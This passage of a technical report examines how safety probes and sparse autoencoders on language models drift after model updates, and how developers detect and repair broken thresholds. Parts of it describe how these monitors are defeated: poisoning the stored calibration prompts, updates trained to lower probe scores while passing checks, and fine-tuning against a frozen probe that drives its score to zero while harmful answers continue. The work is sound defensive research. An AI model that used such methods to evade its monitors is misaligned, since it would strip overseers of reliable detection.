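Each row describes the same ten-point fall. Since the developer does not know b and c in advance, 330 examples is a sensible number to plan for. Large failures take far fewer examples to detect. About 25 prompts per model would probably have been enough to detect the fall from 74% to 37% when Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2.

These numbers apply to each harm category separately, so ten categories could require 3,300 harmful prompts. If each category's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one across the ten even if nothing has changed. Lowering the chance per category to 0.5% reduces the overall chance to about 5%, but raises the requirement from 330 prompts per category to about 560.

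### Checks that need no new labels

Shire and Kim compared several checks a developer can run without labelling anything new. They tested the checks on the 156 combinations of update and layer from their first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts had at least doubled or halved. Apart from the AUROC rule, every check in the table uses only the 1,000 stored harmless prompts used to set the threshold.

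| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Sound combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | More than 89.8% |

The AUROC rule raises an alarm if a probe meets Duan's criterion for either a big drop or an operational failure. It missed nearly all the damage because the updates hardly changed the ranking.

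**The estimated-rate check** uses the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. It treats the scores as normally distributed and estimates how much the share above the threshold T has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Φ is the normal probability function from the earlier worked example. Shire and Kim average G over five separately fitted probes and raise an alarm if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5. G is about 8.8 in the earlier example, where a higher mean and a wider spread raised the rate from 0.6% to 5.5%. This is far above the upper alarm level.

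The direct count divides the number of stored prompts that reach T after the update by the number that reached it before. It doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the distribution, but at a 1% target only about ten of the 1,000 prompts reach T before the update. The estimated-rate check uses all 1,000 scores, so chance affects it less, but it can be wrong if the upper tail is not normal. With only 200 prompts, it ranked the combinations better than the direct count did. A developer with several thousand prompts can rely more on counting and less on the normal assumption.

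**The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = the largest value of |F₀(s) − F₁(s)| over all scores s

where F₀(s) and F₁(s) are the shares of scores at or below s before and after the update. The test flagged the most damage, but it also raised an alarm for nearly half of the sound combinations. The largest gap can occur in the middle of the distribution, far from the threshold. With two samples of 1,000 normal scores, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is enough for an alarm at the usual 5% level. Such a shift would raise a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%.

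**Average thresholded confidence** was originally used to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. It finds the confidence cutoff at which the share of old examples above it equals the known accuracy, then takes the share of new examples above the same cutoff as the accuracy estimate. Shire and Kim adapted it to the operating point. Their version ranked damaged combinations above sound ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), but it flagged fewer than half of the damaged ones because its threshold was badly placed, as it was for many of the frozen probes.

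A general measure of activation similarity would not have revealed this problem. Shire and Kim also computed centred kernel alignment, which scores the similarity of two models' activations for the same prompts from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate at the selected layer roughly tripled.

The estimated-rate check also did badly in some conditions. On the Qwen2.5 update it missed about two-thirds of the few damaged layers. When Shire and Kim shifted all scores by known amounts, it flagged 95% of the damaged cases but cleared only 57% of the sound ones. An alarm from this check is a reason to measure the false-positive rate on a larger set of harmless prompts before changing anything.

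### Why every category needs labelled examples

Testing only harmless prompts doesn't reveal changes in the scores of harmful ones. If an update lowers only the scores of harmful prompts, detection falls but every check based on harmless prompts still passes. For this reason, Berlin uses harmless examples to control the false-positive rate and compares detection between models separately.

An overall detection rate can miss a failure in a small category. Suppose a category makes up 5% of a set of 1,000 harmful prompts, and detection in that category falls from 74% to 24%. Overall detection would fall by only 2.5 points, which is within the set's sampling error of about 2.8 points.

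Shire and Kim produced this kind of failure deliberately. They trained updates of Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 to lower the probe's scores for one harm category while keeping its scores for other prompts unchanged. They did this for three categories, with five training runs each. For one category, three of the five runs with the stronger setting cut detection by at least ten points without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. The updated models' general behaviour also stayed close to that of a normally updated model.

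A small labelled test caught these cases. Shire and Kim set aside 99, 71 and 47 harmful prompts for the three categories and measured how far detection fell in each. The test flagged all eight updates with the stronger setting that had cut detection in the target category by at least ten points, both at the frozen threshold and at a newly set one. It raised no false alarms in 603 clean comparisons, but Shire and Kim had chosen its cutoff to ensure that. They also designed the test after scoring the attack, so no attacker had tried to evade it. The small sets detected losses better than they measured them. The measured loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the loss on the larger evaluation set in only five of nine cases.

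The developer must keep stored test prompts secret and protect them from tampering, because an attacker who can read or alter them may be able to make a damaged component pass.

The developer should also measure detection at the false-positive rate the component uses in production, because the rate can change which probes lose the most detection. In Duan's experiments, high-stakes probes lost more detection than privacy probes at a 1% false-positive rate. At 5%, privacy probes lost more, with a median loss of 13.8 points compared with 6.9 for high-stakes probes.

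### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with many probes and frequent updates may not be able to test them all at once. Duan therefore trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. Its inputs include the kind of update, the layer, the property the probe detects, the probe's original AUROC, and geometric measurements such as the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations and the length of the probe's weight vector.

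Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables, which return the average past loss for similar cases. To test the predictor on something new, Duan left out one update, property, model or family of updates at a time, trained it on the rest and used it to predict the missing cases. The scores below are Spearman correlations between the predicted and actual order of losses, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

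| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

When only 30% of the cases could be tested, testing those with the highest predicted risk first caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using a lookup table or random order. Random order would catch about 30% of the big drops. If the 38-point gain is over random order, the predictor caught about 68% and missed about a third. Big drops made up 30.5% of the cases, so a perfect order would have caught nearly all of them.

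Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". Its average error with all inputs was 0.024 AUROC, about half the 0.05 that counts as a big drop, so it cannot reliably rule one out for a borderline probe. Its advantage over the lookup tables was smallest when the model was new, and Duan had only two models to learn from. It also predicts losses of AUROC, but most of the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found involved almost none. A low predicted risk can justify testing a probe later, but not releasing it untested.

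The predictor mainly saves labelled data, if the developer uses the predicted order to decide which test sets to build or enlarge first. It saves less computation, because a single pass of a prompt through the updated model produces the activations at every layer. The developer can therefore test many probes on that prompt with little more computation than testing one.

### What the tests cost

**Labelled data** is likely to be the largest cost. Harmless prompts can come from ordinary traffic, but someone has to check that they are harmless, because a few harmful ones could distort a 1% rate. Harmful prompts are scarcer, and Berlin notes that new attacks are hard to enumerate and label. The developer can reuse labelled prompts after each update, but has to add new ones as attacks and categories change.

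The tests take little compute. Testing 6,400 harmless and 3,300 harmful prompts takes 9,700 passes through the new model, about 1% of a day's traffic for a service that handles a million requests a day. The model doesn't have to generate answers unless the probe monitors responses. Testing at a 0.1% false-positive rate requires 64,000 harmless prompts, or 6.4% of a day's traffic.

The **storage** needed depends on what the developer keeps. The prompts and one score for each take up very little space. For a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, keeping one averaged activation vector per prompt from one layer, at two bytes per number, takes about 105 megabytes for 6,400 prompts. Keeping one from each of the 80 layers takes 8.4 gigabytes. Keeping a vector for every token at all 80 layers, instead of an average, takes about 840 gigabytes if each prompt is 100 tokens long. Shire and Kim's stored activations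 and scores took up 209 gibibytes (about 224 gigabytes).

The saved activations let the developer test another probe later without the old model. To add new test prompts, the developer has to keep the old model itself, because a new prompt has no earlier score to compare with. Shire and Kim left one update out of their test on harmful-sounding prompts because its model was no longer in their cache when they added the test.

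**Release delay** is harder to estimate. The developer cannot finish the test until the weights, compression and chat template are final, and a late change to any of them means running it again. Scoring the prompts can run at the same time as other release tests. A failed test causes a longer delay, since the developer must repair the component and retest it, or keep the old model in service.

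## Repair and retraining: what each method restores and what it costs

Repairs after a failed test range from changing one number, the threshold, to retraining a network on billions of tokens. The smaller repairs correct scores that have shifted or stretched, but only the larger ones can help a probe that no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Re-setting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the developer runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model, scores them with the unchanged probe and picks a new T using the same rule as before. This requires no new labels, but the developer must have kept the prompts themselves, not just their old scores. For 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens and a model with 7 billion weights, the scoring takes a few seconds on a modern data-centre GPU.

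Shire and Kim re-set the threshold in their nine first-phase comparisons. This returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on the stored prompts used to set the original threshold, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on 1,000 fresh harmless prompts. None of the nine had failed open, but re-setting the threshold also returned the rate to target, within sampling error, when Shire and Kim artificially raised or lowered all the scores.

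Re-setting the threshold does not necessarily restore the old detection rate. The developer gets whatever rate the old probe can achieve on the new model at 1% false positives. When Mistral-7B v0.1 became an instruct model, detection on WildGuardMix fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the re-set, and detection on Aegis also fell slightly. In the other seven comparisons, detection after the re-set was close to its old level or above it.

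The harmless prompts have to come from the same population as the ones the developer originally used. *The Base Case*, the anonymous study of probes across training stages, also tried a re-set, which according to Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless prompts met this condition.

Nobody else should be able to write to the stored set, either. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 stored harmless prompts sits near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who plants ten very high-scoring prompts can raise it above the score of every genuine harmless prompt. Shire and Kim planted the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest after the update. Planting five prompts cut detection by at least ten percentage points in four of the nine comparisons, and planting ten did so in the rest. With ten planted prompts, the component flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

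There is also a shortcut that uses the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores instead of counting the highest ones:

new T = μ₁ + (old T − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the update, as in the two-moment model. Shire and Kim tried this on a different kind of component, one that scores a prompt by its similarity to stored examples, where it failed badly. On Qwen2.5, detection fell to 0.3% or less at most layers, and on Mistral, false positives were 3 to 55 times their target. Counting is safer if the developer has enough prompts.

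### Re-setting from live traffic

A developer who has kept no harmless prompts might use live traffic instead. With quantile transfer, the developer measures the share of unlabelled traffic that scored above T before the update, then sets the new T so that the same share scores above it afterwards. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, this brought false positives to between 0.98 and 1.09 times their target.

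Quantile transfer fails when the share of harmful traffic changes. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the probe catches 4 of them and also flags 10 harmless ones, for 14 flags in all. Quantile transfer sets the new threshold so that it again flags 14 prompts in 1,000. If an attack has raised the number of harmful prompts to 50, the component can catch at most 14 of them, or 28%, however good the probe is. In Shire and Kim's test of this case, detection on Aegis was 21% to 23%. With 250 harmful prompts in 1,000, it was 4% to 5%, so the repair weakens detection most during an attack.

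*Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026, studies probes that predict when a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) will make an error. By Shire and Kim's account, it finds that post-training mostly shifts the probes' scores by a common amount, which preserves their ranking but makes the error probabilities computed from them wrong. Re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs corrects a common shift, but the submission also shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update.

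Suppose a probe's average score rises after an update. If the update raised every score without changing how often the model errs, the developer should subtract the increase. If the model now makes more errors and the probe is detecting them correctly, the developer should leave the scores alone. The unlabelled scores can look identical in both cases. Re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts avoids this problem because the developer already knows those prompts are harmless.

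### Scores with a fixed meaning

Many systems use one score at several thresholds. A developer might block a request at a threshold with 0.1% false positives, send an alert at 1% and pass the conversation to a closer check at 10%. After each update, every team that uses the score would need a new threshold.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, proposes converting raw scores to a scale on which each value always stands for the same false-positive rate. For each release, the developer sorts the new model's scores on n harmless examples from highest to lowest. About k/n of harmless examples score at or above the k-th highest score, so that score gets a false-positive rate of roughly k/n. (The exact formula is (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), because k/n slightly overstates the rate on new examples. For the 50th of 50,000 scores the correction is 0.6%, far less than the sampling error of about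 28%.) The developer then converts each rate to a score using fixed points:

| False-positive rate | Calibrated score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 |
| 0.001% | 0.85 |

Between these points the calibrated score changes linearly with the logarithm of the rate, so a rate of 0.3% gets a score of about 0.40. A team that blocks at 0.50 can keep that threshold through every release, even though the corresponding raw score changes. The conversion table is less than 200 kilobytes, even when the developer fits it on 10 million examples.

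The evidence for this method is thin. Berlin tested it only on the credit-card fraud detector mentioned earlier, using a single split of one dataset. Berlin fitted the conversion on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on 139,315 others. The false-positive rates were 10.05%, 1.02%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%, against targets of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Berlin did not retrain the detector or test a series of releases, so the claim that thresholds stay stable across updates is inferred from the method's design. That is reasonable, because refitting the conversion for each release amounts to resetting every threshold at once, but nobody has measured how well the method works for a probe on a language model.

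The strictest result also needs checking. Berlin notes that 24 legitimate transactions in the fitting sample share the highest score, which would rule out any false-positive rate between zero and 0.04% on that sample, but the paper reports a rate of 0.01%.

Like the simple re-set, the method depends on harmless traffic staying similar, and it does not improve detection.

### Re-estimating the standardisation

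A frozen probe still standardises its inputs with the old model's averages and standard deviations. A developer can recompute these from the updated model's activations and leave w, b and T unchanged. This undoes any shift or stretch that affects a whole coordinate.

The result depends on which prompts the developer uses for the repair. When Shire and Kim used the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, false positives ended at 1.01 to 1.71 times their target. With 1,000 prompts of simulated live traffic, 1% of them harmful, they ended at 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis and at 22 and 24 times on WildGuardMix. In eight of nine comparisons, this was worse than no repair. A set with only harmless prompts had the same effect.

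The worked example with normal scores shows why. Harmless scores there have a mean of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 3, so a half-and-half set has a mean of 1.5. The probe's original offset and threshold are correct only if the standardised data has its zero point at that mean. If the developer instead centres the data on traffic that is 99% harmless, the zero point moves to 0.03, every score rises by 1.47, and the share of harmless prompts above the threshold of 2.33 goes from 1% to about 19%. Centring on prompts with too large a share of harmful examples would lower every score and make the component fail open.

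Most of the benefit seems to come from re-estimating the averages. Across the seven Aegis updates combined, doing only this achieved 76% of the improvement from re-estimating both, with an interval of 64% to 91%.

Restandardisation is useful in few cases because the safe version needs prompts of both classes in their original proportions. A developer who still has those labelled prompts can refit the whole probe with little extra work, and one who has only harmless prompts can reset the threshold instead.

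### Realignment

The methods described so far adjust scores or single coordinates, so they help little when a probe's direction w no longer separates the classes. Realignment tries to fix this by converting the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates, where w still applies.

The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and records the activations. Let X₀ be the old model's activations and X₁ the new model's, each with one row per prompt and with its column averages subtracted. The developer then looks for a matrix A that makes X₁A as close as possible to X₀. There are two common ways to find it.

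**Ridge regression** allows any matrix but penalises large entries. It minimises

‖X₁A − X₀‖² + λ‖A‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

A = (X₁ᵀX₁ + λI)⁻¹ X₁ᵀX₀

where I is the identity matrix. Shire and Kim chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the prompts and checking the fit on the rest.

**Orthogonal Procrustes** allows only rotations and reflections, so it preserves all distances. It minimises ‖X₁A − X₀‖² subject to AᵀA = I. The developer computes the singular value decomposition X₁ᵀX₀ = UΣVᵀ, which splits the matrix into two rotations (or reflections), U and Vᵀ, and a stretch, Σ. Dropping the stretch gives the solution, A = UVᵀ.

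Ridge and Procrustes can both keep values in the right order but put some on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose there is only one coordinate and the update doubles every value, so the right correction is to multiply by 0.5. If the squares of the old values add up to 10, ridge gives A = 20/(40 + λ). This is 0.5 when λ is 0 but 0.4 when λ is 10, which makes the converted values 20% too small. Procrustes can only multiply by 1 or −1, so it leaves the values twice as large as they should be. AUROC would be perfect in both cases because it depends only on the order, but a fixed threshold would flag the wrong number of prompts.

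Realignment needs paired activations, so the developer has to keep either the old model or its activations on a stored set of prompts. Activations for 1,000 prompts at one layer with 4,096 coordinates take up about 8 megabytes. The realignment matrix has almost 17 million entries, but it adds no computation when a linear probe runs, because the developer can multiply it into w once and store the result as the new weights. The same matrix works for every probe at that layer, which makes realignment attractive to a developer with dozens of probes.

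### Why Duan's repairs succeeded and Shire and Kim's did not

Duan tested realignment in a smaller grid of 216 cells. The frozen probe still worked well enough in 105 of them. Duan's repair procedure for the other 111 had four methods, ordered from least to most effort: realignment, score calibration, a small classifier trained on a few labels, and full retraining. Realignment repaired all 111.

| Property | Cells repaired, of 54 | Original AUROC | AUROC after realignment |
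|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High stakes | 24 | Not given for this grid | Not given |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | Not given for this grid | Not given |

A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the privacy and harmfulness probes recovered almost everything they had lost. Duan also tried random rotations and matrices fitted to shuffled pairs of old and new activations. Both made the probes much worse, so the recovery must have come from the real correspondence between the two models.

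Shire and Kim fitted ridge and Procrustes matrices on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, left the probe and threshold unchanged, and measured the false-positive rate. They did this for three groups of nine updates: the first phase, the second phase and their own fine-tuned models. They counted an update as off target if its false-positive rate differed from the target by more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

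| Group | Off target with ridge | Off target with Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Fine-tuned models | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Duan measured ranking in probes that had lost it and found that realignment restored it. Shire and Kim measured the operating point of probes that still ranked well. AUROC also stayed good after realignment in all their cases, but it had not dropped beforehand.

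Duan also reports that no cell needed score calibration, but this doesn't show that the thresholds still worked. Duan's test measures success by AUROC, which would not reveal a need for calibration because calibration normally leaves scores in the same order. Duan gives no false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, so it is unknown how many of the 111 repaired probes also had a working threshold.

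It is not settled why ridge did worse at the threshold. Shrinkage, as in the one-coordinate example, is an obvious possible cause, but Shire and Kim's prediction about it failed. They had expected ridge to reduce the spread of scores to between 70% and 95% of its old value, and Procrustes to keep it within 5% of that value. The number of prompts may also matter, because a matrix with 17 million entries can fit 1,000 prompts very closely and still convert other prompts poorly.

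With Procrustes, the remaining error was mostly a shift and stretch of the harmless scores. The two-moment model predicted the resulting false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in all 81 cases. A developer can therefore realign first to recover the ranking, then reset the threshold. The new threshold should be based on harmless prompts that were not used to fit the matrix, because the matrix will work unusually well on the prompts used to fit it.

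Realignment may also recover less after heavier training than Duan used. In *Fighting the drift*, the anonymous study of frozen probes across post-training stages, realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe. But Shire and Kim report that it sometimes levelled off below the refit, and sometimes left the probe worse than leaving it unchanged would have.

Poisoning is less dangerous here than when re-setting the threshold. When Shire and Kim planted high-scoring harmful prompts in the fitting set, making up to 1% of it, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases.

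### Refitting the probe

To refit, the developer repeats the original fitting procedure on the updated model, including the choice of threshold. In Duan's results, refitting recovered a median of 98% of lost AUROC, which suggests that it is the most reliable repair for a linear probe. Refitted probes can also benefit from improvements in the new model. Shire and Kim's refitted probes scored slightly higher than the originals, by a median of 0.006, in all eight sets of layers from updates that turned base models into instruct models.

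Labelling is usually the largest part of the work, and how much is needed depends on what the probe monitors. If it classifies user prompts, the labels depend only on the text, so the developer can use the same 4,000 labelled prompts for every new model. If it monitors the model's responses, the updated model will write different ones, so the developer has to either label the new responses or accept training examples from an older model.

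Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a separate text classifier instead of people to label responses. They trained each probe on 500 responses from Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, and retrained probes after several kinds of fine-tuning. They conclude that retraining is enough to recover high accuracy, but their results are mixed. After supervised fine-tuning, retrained probes reached an AUROC of 0.958, about the same as the old probes' 0.957. After preference training guided by the text classifier, retrained probes reached only 0.770, while old probes that had not been used in the training reached 0.866.

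One possible reason is a shortage of toxic examples. Preference training cut the share of toxic responses from 23% to 11%, so 500 new responses would contain about 55 toxic ones. An update that makes a model safer may therefore make it harder to collect the harmful responses that a refit needs. Wehner and Fritz also warn that their results are noisy and come from one training run per condition, so the gap could be due to chance.

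More labels reduce a probe's error only up to a point, and the error that remains depends partly on the model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* fitted truthfulness probes at several points in OLMo-3 7B's pre-training, using a million labels each time. The error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released base model.

A refit can also cause negative flips, so the developer should count them, as after any other update.

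### Probes that take part in training

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training signal, penalising the model when the probe classifies its activations as harmful. This threatens the probe's validity far more than an ordinary update does, because the training rewards any change that lowers the score.

For *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen compared three ways of handling the probe. They fitted it on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from a public dataset, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and a Llama model whose refusals they had removed. For a single linear probe, the penalty on each token of a response was

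max(0, 1 + score)

so it vanished once the score fell to −1 or below.

| Regime | What happens after each of the 50 model updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | The penalty falls to zero, but the model still gives harmful answers |
| Continuously updated | 2,000 more training steps from the probe's current weights | Harmful answers fall substantially |
| Retrained | A new probe from scratch, with 5,000 steps | Similar to continuous updating |

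When the probe was frozen, fine-tuning moved the activations of harmful and harmless responses together, in the direction that lowers the score, until both were on the harmless side of the boundary. The two classes stayed separable, and the model kept complying with harmful requests. This is the common shift from the earlier algebra, except that here it was produced deliberately through training. In the other two regimes, the probe's direction turned by up to about 90° over the run, compared with 17° to 35° in the ordinary updates that Tsatsos measured.

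Updating the probe required no new labels, because the researchers ran the same 1,500 stored responses through the changing model each time. Over 50 updates, continuous updating takes 100,000 probe training steps, while retraining from scratch takes 250,000. The results were similar, so continuous updating seems sufficient.

A newly fitted linear probe still worked after the models were trained against a probe. Its AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. A developer who trains this way should fit a fresh probe afterwards for monitoring. The side effects on behaviour were larger. The models almost never refused outright, and often reinterpreted the request as something innocent (they answered a question about making a bomb with a harmless recipe, for example) or produced incoherent text. In a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B,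 a reasoning model, the answers stayed coherent and the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single probe.

### Rebuilding a sparse autoencoder

Rebuilding a sparse autoencoder takes far more data than refitting a probe, because the autoencoder has to learn thousands of features. Refitting a probe on 4,000 prompts of 100 tokens each uses 400,000 tokens. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, includes one with 32,768 features for a single layer of a 26-layer model. Google trained it on 8 billion tokens, 20,000 times as many as the probe refit.

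In a smaller effort, *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders for the first-generation Gemma 2B on 150 million tokens each. Each run took about 3 hours on four of Google's TPU v4 chips, and all the runs together took about a week.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports the compute used to train transcoders, networks that use sparse features to imitate what part of a layer computes. Most runs on a single layer took about 3 hours on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 GPU-hours, or 28 each. The training runs and searches for good settings at just one layer of that model took about 300 GPU-hours. A developer who can reuse the old settings after an update might avoid much of that search.

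After training a new dictionary, the developer has to work out again what the relevant features represent and retrain every classifier that uses them. This is because feature numbers don't carry over, so feature 512 in the new dictionary is unrelated to feature 512 in the old one. One of the evaluations in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* required 50,000 to 80,000 judgements by Claude, plus about 40 GPU-hours to collect activations.

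A crosscoder can help connect the old model's features to the new one's. It is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, and it shows which features they share and which belong to only one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that models of 1 to 2 billion weights require 8 GPU-hours each to collect activations and 10 to train the crosscoder, or 26 for a pair. Llama-3.1-8B requires 2.5 to 3 times as many. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports about 6 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, to compare two stages of a model's training and 12 hours to compare three. It also reports that training sparse autoencoders for several layers can take days.

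These figures are for small models, and they rise with model size and the number of layers. But if the old dictionary still reconstructs the new model's activations well, as it often did in Kissane and colleagues' tests, the developer can keep it and refit only the classifier that uses its features.

### The costs side by side

For probe repairs, the table assumes a model with about 7 billion weights. It leaves out the regression test that should follow each repair, which can require more prompts than the repair itself.

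| Method | Data | Computing | What it restores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold re-set | 1,000 stored harmless prompts | One pass through the new model, a few seconds | False-positive rate | Cannot recover lost ranking |
| Berlin's calibration | Harmless examples, about 64,000 for a 0.1% rate | One pass per release | False-positive rate at every threshold | No test yet on successive releases |
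| Quantile transfer | 1,000 unlabelled prompts from traffic | One pass, plus the old scores | False-positive rate, if traffic stays the same | Misses most attacks when their share rises |
| Restandardisation | The probe's training prompts, both classes | One pass | Most of the false-positive rate | Very high false positives if fitted on live traffic |
| Realignment | 1,000 unlabelled prompts | One pass through each model and a matrix calculation | Ranking | Threshold often still wrong |
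| Refit | 500 to 4,000 labelled examples | One pass and a logistic regression | Ranking, and the operating point with a new threshold | New labels if the probe monitors responses |
| Crosscoder for two models | About 400 million tokens in one study | 26 GPU-hours for small models, 65 to 78 for 8 billion weights | A link between old and new features | Classifiers still need refitting |
| New sparse autoencoder, one layer | 150 million to 8 billion tokens | About 3 hours on four TPU chips at the low end | Features fitted to the new model | Features need interpreting again |
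| New transcoder, all layers of a 4-billion-weight model | Not stated | About 28 GPU-hours, plus any search for settings | The same | The same |

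## Components built to work across model versions

Developers can repair a component after an update changes the model's activations, but they can also prepare before the update. They can design a probe that depends less on one model's coordinates, restrict how training may change the activations, or use a guard that takes only text as input.

### Describing an input by its angles to examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid a model's own coordinates altogether. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each input by the angles between its activation vector and the anchors' vectors. For anchors a₁ to aₖ, the description of an input x is

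r(x) = [s(x, a₁), s(x, a₂), …, s(x, aₖ)]

s(x, a) = arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (|h(x)| × |h(a)|) )

where h(x) is the activation vector for x and |h(x)| is its length. The list has one number per anchor, however long the activation vectors are, so a probe trained on these angles fits a model of any width.

Suppose model A has two numbers per vector and model B has three, and a developer chooses three anchors:

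| Text | Vector in model A | Vector in model B | Angle to the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1, a request for a soup recipe | (1, 0) | (2, 2, 1) | 63.4° |
| Anchor 2, a request for a bomb design | (0, 1) | (−2, 1, 2) | 26.6° |
| Anchor 3, a request for a poison | (1, 1) | (0, 3, 3) | 18.4° |
| New prompt | (1, 2) | (−2, 4, 5) | |

For anchor 1, the cosine is 1/(√5 × 1) ≈ 0.447 in model A and 9/(√45 × 3) ≈ 0.447 in model B, so the angle is 63.4° in both. The other angles also agree. A probe might subtract the average angle to the two harmful anchors from the angle to the harmless one:

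63.4 − (26.6 + 18.4)/2 = 40.9

The new prompt gets this score in either model, although no ordinary probe could run on both. In two real models the scores would match only roughly, and testing would have to show whether the match is close enough.

Angles stay the same when an update rotates all the vectors or multiplies them by the same factor, provided the developer also runs the anchors through the updated model. But adding the same vector to everything changes the angles. For example, if an update of model A adds (3, 0) to the prompt and all three anchors, the angles become 26.6°, 8.1° and 12.5°, and the score falls from 40.9 to 16.2. Shire and Kim found that a shared shift of this kind makes up a large part of the change in real updates, so an anchored probe has no built-in protection against the most common threshold failure.

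In another portable design, Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activation vectors, without losing task performance. They report that these probes are unaffected by affine transformations of the activation space, which include shifts, rotations and stretches.

### Using every layer

Models also differ in depth, so layer 20 of one may correspond to layer 26 of another. Bakker and Louizos avoid matching layers by joining the vectors from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. They call this a "global" anchored probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, it turns 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers into 300 angles. They don't rescale the layers first, so layers whose vectors have larger magnitudes affect the angles more.

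To move the probe to another model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once, without labels, and leaves the probe's weights unchanged. *ACT-ViT*, an earlier system that Bakker and Louizos discuss, instead trains a new adapter for each model.

### Transfer between different models

Bakker and Louizos trained probes for three kinds of task:

- **Trivia.** The probe predicts the correct option in a multiple-choice question from the activations just before the model answers. Another version predicts which option the model will choose. These probes use 300 anchors.
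- **Safety.** Each model responds to prompts from BeaverTails or Toxic-chat, two public safety datasets, and Llama Guard labels the responses safe or unsafe. The probe predicts the label from the activations for the response, using 600 anchors.
- **Mathematics.** The probe predicts, after 128 tokens of a solution, whether the final answer will be correct. It uses 300 anchors.

The trivia and safety tests used six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. The mathematics test used four models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Each model in turn was the target for probes trained on the others. The table gives AUROC. "Chosen source" means the probe came from the model whose probe transferred best among the other source models, a choice that needs no labels from the target.

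| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
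| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

The trivia rows are for predicting the correct option. Anchored probes perform about as well as ordinary ones on the same model, so anchoring itself reduces performance very little.

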